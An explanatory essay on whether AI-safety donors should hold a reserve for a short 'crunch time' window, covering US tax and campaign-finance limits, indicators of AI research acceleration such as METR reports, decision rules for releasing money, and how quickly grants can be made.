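| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | None | Yes |
| Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed, but not as its main purpose | None | No |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | None | No |
| Candidate's campaign | Not its purpose | Unlimited | $3,500 per election in 2025–26 | No |

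Most charities can choose an Internal Revenue Service test that ties their lobbying limit to their budget. A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact lawmakers. The limit never exceeds $1 million. Nonpartisan research doesn't count towards it, so a charity can spend freely on studying a problem and working out possible solutions, but can spend little on lobbying for a bill. Tax-deductible money is therefore better suited to preparing for a political opening than to acting once one comes.

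Social welfare organisations can lobby when an opening comes, but few large donors fund them. Private foundations can fund only their nonpartisan work and have to monitor the grants closely, and most donor-advised funds won't support them. The EA Forum post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* notes that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a social welfare organisation, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million. The companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI, so the gap on AI alone is smaller.

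The donor also gives up her tax deduction. In the post's example, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax. For the same personal cost, she could give $658,750 to a social welfare organisation. Each of those dollars has to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charitable gift. She should choose between the two kinds of gift before she starts saving, because she can't take money back out of a donor-advised fund when an opening comes.

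### What many small donors can do

Saving more doesn't raise the legal limit on gifts to candidates. Under the Federal Election Commission's limits for 2025–26, one person could give a candidate a total of $7,000 across the primary and general elections. A donor with a $10 million reserve could still give only $7,000, while 1,000 people giving the maximum could provide $7 million. The donor can't give more through friends, because federal law forbids giving in someone else's name.

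She could put the whole $10 million into a super PAC, but the candidate wouldn't control how it was spent, and it would probably buy less airtime. In the last 60 days before a general election, broadcasters have to charge candidates their lowest advertising rate, while super PACs pay the market price. If the market price were three times the lowest rate, a super PAC would need $21 million to buy as much airtime as the 1,000 donors' $7 million.

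Besides giving money, small donors can show that a group has broad support, which one large cheque can't do. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, especially wanted more individual donors, at any amount, because they would show a broader base of support.

The right to give to candidates also expires. Someone who gives nothing in one election can't give double in the next, and after a candidate's primary, she can generally give that candidate only the general-election amount. A US citizen with $100,000 outside a donor-advised fund could have given the full $7,000 to each of 14 candidates in 2026. If she had waited until September, when attention surged, she could have given most of them only $3,500 each.

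## Could donors tell in time that the period had begun?

The start of crunch time may be much harder to see than the obvious surge of public attention in September 2026, because it would happen inside companies that keep their best models and most of their data private. The break-even condition accounts for this problem through q, the chance that the window comes and the donor recognises it in time. The 40% used earlier would follow from a 50% chance that the window comes and an 80% chance that she recognises it. If her chance of recognising it is only 40%, q falls to 20% and the product in the favourable example falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

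### The fire alarm debate

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would make it clear to everyone that AGI was near. He described an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

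Yudkowsky's explanation was that people fear looking foolish. He argued that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and that the alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expected no such signal for AGI, because experts don't agree on which achievement would show that it was close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that people who hold back will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case."

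Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied in 2021 that a fire alarm was the wrong comparison. She argued that groups often respond to danger without one, as evidence builds up and people discuss it. She also doubted that embarrassment was the main thing stopping people from acting on AI risk.

Events since then support parts of both arguments. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that many people once expected to signal AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI systems have done all of these, and, as Yudkowsky predicted, most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. But in September 2026 one researcher's resignation changed the public debate within days, and in November a single report led many forecasters to shorten their timelines. Nobody had agreed on either event as a threshold in advance, which fits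 Grace's account better.

A donor with $100,000 avoids much of Yudkowsky's problem, because she only has to convince herself. When a foundation's board must approve the release of $1 billion, its trustees are more like the students in the smoke, because one who calls for the money too early may look foolish in front of colleagues.

### What the public measures can and can't show

The best-known indicator is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. On the November trend, a donor who planned to release her reserve when the horizon reached a working month, or about 167 hours, would do so around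 September 2027.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, that error equals about four months of progress. The donor's trigger could therefore go off about four months early or late, which is a third of a 12-month window.

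Sampling error can be larger still. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. In November the longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, close to her original guess, though METR had moved to a harder set of tasks by then.

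Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. It is also unclear where on this scale a donor should set her trigger. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, couldn't say what horizon an AI would need to replace an AI company's human programmers, and doubted that any finite horizon would be enough. They work at the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published AI 2027, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion.

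A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers may also be weak evidence of research judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up on skills that are harder to check. The time horizon could rise a long way before AI systems are any good at deciding which experiment to run next.

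OpenAI's estimates of its agents' success, such as the rise to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, reflect real research more closely because they cover work that its own staff gave to agents. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate understates progress if they try harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to pick tasks that suit the agents. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome.

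In the same report, OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for a lot of human help, and in the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so nobody outside the company could have checked the claim.

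The activity of AI agents is easier to measure than the pace of research, though it is weak evidence of that pace. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. But high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and hold back progress.

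### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct test. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

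The estimate rests partly on AECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 based on the 1.9 figure, or 1.3 based on the 1.4 figure.

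Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would mean that AI was helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities depend on both computing power and methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour, and if these matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for the best ideas being used up sooner, she arrives at a roughly tenfold increase, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

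Google DeepMind has made mixed statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress. Decrypt reported in October that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may cover different months. Both could also be true of the same months if AI did much of the work behind a new model but other obstacles kept the yearly rate of progress steady.

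In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Extrapolations from METR's horizons gave lengths for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time that were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. At METR's doubling time, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary research. It is weaker evidence against METR's work at Anthropic, because agents that are reliable only on short tasks can still save a lot of time for a researcher who gives them hundreds of those tasks.

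### Why outsiders find out late

AI companies use their models internally before they sell them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, is AI improving its own successors.) Companies can also run a model with far more computing power than a customer would buy, so outsiders may underestimate even the models they can use.

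A change in the rate of progress also takes time to measure. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025 but published its assessment in November 2026. That 13-month delay is longer than Cotra's default for all of crunch time. The window didn't necessarily open in October 2025, since factors other than AI probably contributed to the early acceleration. But a donor who relies on assessments like METR's could easily learn that the window has opened only when it is mostly over.

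Secrecy adds to the delay. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so donors can read METR's conclusions but few of the reasons for them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read a confidential version, in which Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A donor who planned to give once the speed-up reached a factor of two would not have acted on the public version.

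Specialists were surprised too. The AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts less than three months before METR's report, and even its most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's figures (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have known better, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

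Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that finding out whether, how and why AI speeds up AI research would be a step towards an earlier warning. She wanted people to check benchmark scores against real work. As an example, she cited a METR trial that compared software developers' speed with and without AI. It found that AI slowed them down, although she didn't expect that result to last. OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

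Reports published on fixed dates would help donors more than reports tied to product launches, because a company can delay a launch or use a model only internally. A donor can also improve her own chances, since a grant to METR this year could raise q for every donor holding a reserve.

### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 15% chance the window will open within six months. She watches an indicator that fires 80% of the time if the window will open in that period and 20% of the time if it won't. In 1,000 such situations, the window would open in 150, and the indicator would fire in 120 of those. It would also fire in 170 of the other 850. So if the indicator fires, the chance that the window will open within six months is 120 out of 290, or about 41%. If it doesn't fire, the chance is about 4%.

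So the alarm nearly triples her estimate but is still more likely to be false than true. If she checks every six months and no window opens for two years, she has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. A donor who spends everything at the first alarm could easily have nothing left when the window opens.

A second indicator of the same quality would raise a donor's estimate from 41% to 74% if it were independent of the first. But real indicators overlap. METR's time horizons and Anthropic's index both measure performance on well-specified tasks, so both may mislead her for the same reason. Suppose that, once the first has fired, the second fires 90% of the time if the window is opening and 60% of the time if it isn't. Seeing both would then raise her estimate only to 51%.

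Whether she should spend at 41% depends on what the money would achieve if the alarm were false. Suppose a dollar spent at once does 2 units of good if the window has opened and 1 if it hasn't. Waiting until she is certain uses up half the window, so the dollar does only 1 unit if the window was real. If the alarm was false, the dollar she kept is worth 1.2 units, because a window may still come later. On these numbers, she should spend at 41%, because spending is better whenever the chance of a real window is above about 17%.

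The threshold is much higher for spending that makes sense only during the critical period. If a false alarm led her to fund AI research that better models would soon make obsolete, the dollar might do 0.3 units of good, so she should wait until the chance that the period has begun is above 47%. At 41%, she should make the grants that are worthwhile whether or not it has begun, such as those for faster ways to check AI work, and save the rest of her money.

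### Rules for releasing the money

A donor who writes down her rule for when to start giving is less likely to keep finding reasons to wait. She has to define the event carefully. Cotra (2026) notes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast for someone with timelines of a few years.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety rules, contains a trigger that donors could use to judge whether the period had begun, although the policy itself has nothing to do with donations. As Cotra describes the version that took effect in July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or be likely to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather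 than more computing power.

A single threshold is easy to understand and hard to dispute until measurements come close to it. In August, Anthropic said the speed-up was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the condition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. A donor who would release money only when Anthropic confirmed the crossing would still have been waiting in early November, almost four months after METR thought it might have happened.

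A rule based on several indicators depends less on any one measurement. Suppose three independent indicators each had the example's 80% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate. If the donor acted when any two fired, she would catch 90% of windows and have a false alarm 10% of the time. An alarm would then raise her estimate from 15% to 60%. The advantage would shrink if the indicators tended to be wrong together, so she should choose ones that could fail for different reasons. She might combine METR's time horizon with outside estimates of the speed-up at two or more companies, and with a sign that companies have stopped selling their best models.

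A panel of experts could respond to developments that nobody had put on a list. If companies gave its members confidential access, it could also weigh the evidence that METR had to leave out. But experts can be wrong together, as the forecasts from August 2026 show, and panel members can dismiss warning signs because the others seem calm, like the people in the room full of smoke. They could reduce that risk by writing down their estimates before they hear anyone else's.

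Releasing the reserve in stages limits the damage from a false alarm. If a donor with $100,000 releases a quarter of it at each trigger, she would lose at most $25,000 to the first mistake. But the later triggers may come too late. Suppose she makes a release each time AI progress reaches two, four, eight and 16 times its old rate. On Cotra's simplest extrapolation, the rate would double again within six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. Even if the donor learned of each doubling immediately, the four payments would fall at months 0, 6, 9 and 10.5 of a 12-month window, with half the money arriving in the last three months.

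She could avoid this by setting dates for the later payments. The first trigger would release $25,000, and the rest would follow after two, four and six months unless new evidence had made the window look less likely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. This rule would work in either case, because it would spend the whole reserve by the middle of a real window and leave most of it intact if she recognised a false alarm within two months.

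### Has the window already opened?

Several well-informed people write as though the critical period has begun. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls for pulling the emergency brakes almost immediately. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Cotra calculates that if the rate of progress keeps doubling in ever shorter steps, extreme superintelligence would arrive within a year, though she calls this a naive extrapolation.

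Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

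These forecasts are less independent than they look because Cotra, Shlegeris and Lifland's group were all reacting to METR's report. A donor should therefore count them as one strong warning rather than three. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.3 times than two times, all three will have changed their forecasts too much.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), MacAskill's colleague at Forethought, greatly shortened his estimate of the time until AI fully automates AI research, but became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. The feedback behind such an explosion could weaken if researchers ran out of computing power for experiments, because extra AI labour would then produce little extra research. He argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strictest version of this worry, but that the shortage could still slow progress later, and he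 considers an explosion "far from inevitable". He added in a later version that even his shorter timeline depends on taking METR's report at face value. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Cotra proposes two thresholds for crunch time, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has reached the earlier one, the start of large-scale automation of AI research. The later one, full or almost full automation, is still some way off. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt without help, and people still set the company's research priorities.

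The earlier threshold is more useful to a donor because the later one might leave her almost no time to spend the money. By the earlier threshold, the window has probably opened at one company, although an explosion may not follow. Under the staged rule, METR's report would have triggered her first payment of $25,000 on 5 November, and the next would be due in early January. If the window opened with Anthropic's July models and lasts 12 months, nearly five months of it had passed by early December.

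## Could reserved money be moved and spent fast enough?

Even a donor who recognises the window on its first day needs time to turn her reserve into research. She has to sell her investments, transfer the cash, and find, check and fund a project. The people she funds then have to hire staff or buy computing power before they can produce anything. These delays largely determine f, the share of her reserve she can spend in time.

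### From decision to result

A donor who holds an index fund can sell quickly. A sale of listed US shares settles on the next working day, and a bank transfer may take another day. Someone whose wealth is in a private AI company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale or lists its shares. Even after a listing, a lock-up normally stops insiders from selling for about six months.

The Information reported in *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* that Anthropic had considered longer lock-ups than usual. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 18 November 2026 and opened at $111.50 a share. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that two days later the price was $88.30 and insiders still had billions of locked-up shares. An employee who decided that week that crunch time had begun couldn't have sold those shares.

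Choosing a project can take just as long. People who urge donors to give early say that good AI safety projects often wait three to six months for a decision. A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn, takes six to eight months. The fund also makes Speculation Grants throughout the year, and most organisations receive that money within a month of approval. BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* gives a target of about five working days for grants of up to $10,000, most of which have paid for computing and model access. Manifund can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after one of its grantmakers recommends a grant (Manifund, 2025).

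The table adds up the delays for two donors. One has cash and a list of research teams she already trusts, and pays for AI labour. The other has shares she can't sell until a lock-up ends, knows no grantees, and pays for new staff.

| Step | Cash and trusted grantees | Unlisted shares and no grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the asset | 0 days | 180 days |
| Transfer the cash | 2 days | 14 days |
| Find and check a project | 2 days | 90 days |
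| Pay the grantee | 7 days | 30 days |
| Buy AI access or hire staff | 1 day | 90 days |
| Produce a first useful result | 28 days | 28 days |
| **Total** | **40 days** | **432 days** |

The transfer times and the 90 days for hiring are guesses, and 90 days is optimistic because finding and training people can take most of a year. The 28 days come from the METR investigation of OpenAI's agents, which took four weeks from the agreement to the final report. The second donor's wait is 180 days only if her company lists its shares on the day she decides to sell.

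A six-month window lasts about 183 days, so the first donor has a result more than four months before it closes, and the second gets hers eight months after. Even if the second donor looked for projects during the lock-up and bought AI labour instead of hiring, she would need 253 days. If she had held cash from the start and bought AI labour, she would need about 151 days even without knowing any grantees, and would finish a month before the window closed. The lock-up therefore delays her more than her lack of contacts does.

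Even if the first result comes early, some of the reserve may not be useful. The first donor's money reaches a working team on day 12. If each piece of work takes 28 days, anything the team starts in the last 28 days will finish too late, which leaves 143 days of useful spending. For a grant that pays a researcher's salary for a year, f is then at most 39%. If one team used AI as heavily as METR's three investigators did, f could reach 95% for a reserve of $10 million, but only about 1% for a reserve of $1 billion.

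Cook and Corlouer guess that a funder could spend a tenth of its money in the last six months. That figure is therefore too low for a prepared donor with $10 million and too high for an employee who can't sell their shares.

### What Fast Grants achieved

The closest precedent for emergency research funding on this timescale is Fast Grants, a private programme for COVID-19 science that began in April 2020. Its founders wrote in the online magazine Future (2021) that they launched it about ten days after having the idea. The application form took less than 30 minutes to complete, and they received 4,000 serious applications within a week. They made the first grants within 48 hours. Later rounds, which often needed a closer look at earlier results, took up to two weeks. Over 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000 each. The National Institutes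 of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application.

Reviewing took little labour. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications between them, each working for perhaps 20 to 40 hours. At least three reviewers read each application that won funding, but one or two enthusiastic reviewers were enough to approve it. At the same rate, reviewers could allocate $1 billion in 8,000 to 16,000 hours, or 8 to 16 people working full time for six months.

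The programme could move this fast because it accepted only scientists who ran their own laboratories or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19. They had staff and equipment and mostly lacked money. AI safety has far fewer such teams. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, argues that the field lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects. A call for proposals at the start of crunch time might attract thousands of applications, but few from groups that could use $5 million by the following month.

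In a survey of recipients, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said it had gone faster by a few months. Recipients have reason to overstate the grant's effect, and the founders thought most of them might eventually have found money elsewhere. The founders' best judgement was that some quite important work happened perhaps six months sooner. That was a useful gain in a pandemic that lasted years, but in a six-month window it would determine whether there was any result at all.

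Money didn't speed up everything. The founders paid for trials of existing drugs in the United States, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. AI research would rarely need an ethics board's approval, but much of it needs an AI company's permission, which can be just as slow to get.

Fast Grants also didn't change the timeline for vaccines, which the founders considered by far the most important part of the response. They partly credited the vaccines' speed to three grants that the NIH had made to the University of Texas at Austin before 2020. Because of those grants, researchers already had a stabilised version of the virus's spike protein, which Moderna and BioNTech both used. Money given before the pandemic therefore contributed to the vaccines, while money given quickly during it helped with testing, tracking variants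 and some clinical work.

The founders had no reserve either, and raised the money during the emergency. Several people gave seven-figure sums without ever speaking to them. If crunch time is as obvious as a pandemic, new donors may give just as quickly. A reserve would therefore add more if only a few specialists can see what is happening.

### Why size slows a funder down

Coefficient Giving has shown that a very large funder can also decide quickly. In 2026 it approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field, more than twice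 what it had committed in all of 2024.

The 12-day grant is a favourable example. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so a grantmaker could check his reputation in an afternoon. His institute still had to hire people after the approval.

The size of a grant is also a poor guide to how much the grantee will spend within six months. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. If both spend evenly, Redwood will use about $17.5 million in the first six months and Epoch about $11 million. A funder planning for a short window would have to ask grantees for budgets in which most of the money goes to AI labour in the first few months.

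Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. To commit a $10 billion reserve within six months, a funder would have to approve about $1.7 billion a month, nearly five times Coefficient Giving's pace in August. The funder would have to hire and train the extra grantmakers before the critical period began.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on catastrophic risks, slowed down as it grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, with a few applicants waiting much longer, and acknowledges that the fund couldn't reliably answer urgent applications in time. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds expects its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff, to respond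 more slowly in its first months than later. A donor who starts a grantmaking organisation on the day the window opens would spend much of the window in that slow early phase.

### What a donor can arrange in advance

MacAskill's third kind of spending prepares a donor to give more and faster later. This mostly means completing the steps in the table before the window opens. The donor can start by approving grants in advance. She and a research team would write down how the team would use $25,000 or $5 million, which AI systems it would use, and who would check the results. She would also confirm that the team can legally receive the money. When her release rule is met, she would only have to check whether the plan still made sense.

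Such plans go out of date quickly when AI systems improve every few months, so a donor gets more use from a clear purpose and a team she trusts than from a detailed list of experiments. Fast Grants let recipients redirect their money to any research related to COVID-19 and asked for little more than open publication and a one-paragraph monthly update. She could offer the same terms.

She could also pay a team now, on condition that it keeps the money until the window opens. The sale, transfer and payment would then already be done. But she couldn't choose a different team later, and a team that is short of cash may be tempted to spend the money early.

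A funder can delegate to regrantors, people who each receive a budget and decide alone which projects to support. In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation, because giving a successful regrantor more money is simpler than hiring and managing professional grantmakers. Manifund was raising money for the programme at the time, and nobody has tested regranting with large sums. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. If a funder gave 200 regrantors $5 million each to spend in six months, each would have to make two or three grants of that size every working day. In practice they would have to make much larger grants, which need different skills and more checking.

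A donor could also make standing agreements with research teams, promising to buy a specific piece of work, such as a test of whether a new model hides its abilities, at a fixed price whenever she asks for it. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* recommends such purchase agreements and gives the example of a $10,000 agreement for three long essays. It also describes a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch that spared the staff constant worry about cash flow. The two could work together in crunch time. A team needs money for AI labour on the first day, and a loan could cover that until the work is done and the purchase agreement pays.

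Donors can learn whom to trust cheaply by making small grants now. In August 2023 Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million in 2026, its largest AI safety grant ever. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, a month before Timaeus, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying the inside of AI models. Manifund picked these cases because they went well, so they don't show how often small grants succeed, but they do show how long learning can take. A donor who first came across Timaeus during a 12-month window would have had to judge it on almost no evidence.

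The systems for making payments should also exist beforehand. Manifund's *Find funding fast* describes how a donor, Leo Gao, asked Manifund for help with small grants and launched a programme the same day, because Manifund could already handle the logistics. Fast Grants likewise used systems that the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, had built for an earlier grant programme.

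The donor with $100,000 can do most of this on a small scale. She might give two teams $2,500 each this year, see which uses the money better, and agree with that team on what it would do with $25,000. If spending this 5% of her reserve raises f from 0.3 to 0.6, the amount she can spend in time nearly doubles.

### Where to keep the money

The choice of account affects both how fast a US donor can pay and whom she can pay.

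| Where the money waits | What it can pay for | Who decides | When she gets a tax deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | Anything legal, including individuals and companies | The donor | When she gives to a charity |
| Donor-advised fund | Mostly established charities | The donor recommends, the provider approves | When she pays in |
| Private foundation | Charities, and others with extra legal work | Its board | When she pays in |
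| Pooled fund run by a charity | Whatever fits the fund's purpose | The fund's managers | When she pays in |

Committing to charities too early can be a mistake. One donor put a good part of their wealth in a donor-advised fund and regretted it within about a year, because they had come to think that the best opportunities weren't charities. Someone suggested a swap in which another donor would fund the non-charity project and the first would give the same amount from the donor-advised fund to a charity the other chose. That could work in an ordinary year, but in crunch time the donor would have to find a partner on an already tight schedule. Another reader thought the donor's mistake was postponing the choice, and that they might have found the better opportunities sooner if they had tried to make real grants that year, which again favours giving a little now.

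The restriction affects research as well as politics. An independent researcher who wants money from a donor-advised fund first needs a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives the grant and passes it on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the same requirement for individuals. Finding a sponsor can delay a grant, but Manifund arranges sponsorship for people who make grants through its platform, so a donor can avoid some of the delay by opening an account there in advance. Manifund invites people who have at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to open one.

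Money in a personal account can still be spent on anything, and the donor usually gets the same deduction later if it does go to a charity. But US taxpayers can generally deduct cash gifts to charities only up to 60% of their income in a year, so someone who saves for five years and then gives everything at once may have to spread the deduction over later years. A donor whose shares have grown tenfold may also owe about 21% of the proceeds in federal tax, at the top rate, if she sells them to pay an independent researcher. She would owe nothing on the gain if she gave the shares directly to a charity.

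G varies even among donor-advised funds. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, offers a basic account that holds the money in low-risk funds. Any gain helps pay the charity's costs, so the donor's balance never grows. A reserve in such an account would lose value to inflation every year.

A private foundation gives a wealthy family more control, but it takes months to set up and must generally pay out about 5% of its assets a year. The foundation could meet that requirement with the preparatory grants it ought to make anyway.

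A small donor's fastest route may be to give to an existing pooled fund on the day the window opens, because its managers already know the field and have payment systems running. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to make quick grants and has committed to more than 150, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. But if hundreds of savers gave in the same week, the fund could become as slow as the Long-Term Future Fund did. A donor could ask the managers now how much extra money they could use within three months.

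The donor with $100,000 would be sensible to put money in a donor-advised fund only if she is confident that charities will be the best recipients, and to keep the rest in her own name.

### What if the donor's aims change?

Money in a personal account is also the easiest to spend on something else. The donor might have children, lose interest in AI or decide to buy a house. Philanthropists call a change in a donor's aims before the money is given "value drift". If the chance that she abandons her plan is 5% a year (an invented figure), it reaches about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. Value drift is therefore a small risk for someone who expects the critical period in 2028 and a large one for a patient philanthropist.

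An irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation, which MacAskill and Davidson discussed on Forethought's podcast, would guard against this. The foundation's constitution would bind it to the purpose she wrote down, even if she later changed her mind.

This prevents her plan from being changed for bad reasons, but also for good ones. The donor who regretted using a donor-advised fund had learned something, but couldn't act on it because they had already transferred the money. A constitution that required the foundation to spend everything on AI labour for alignment research would waste the money if AI systems turned out to be bad at alignment research. The members of an independent board may also come to enjoy running a large foundation and find reasons to keep it going, and the donor would no longer have the power to stop them.

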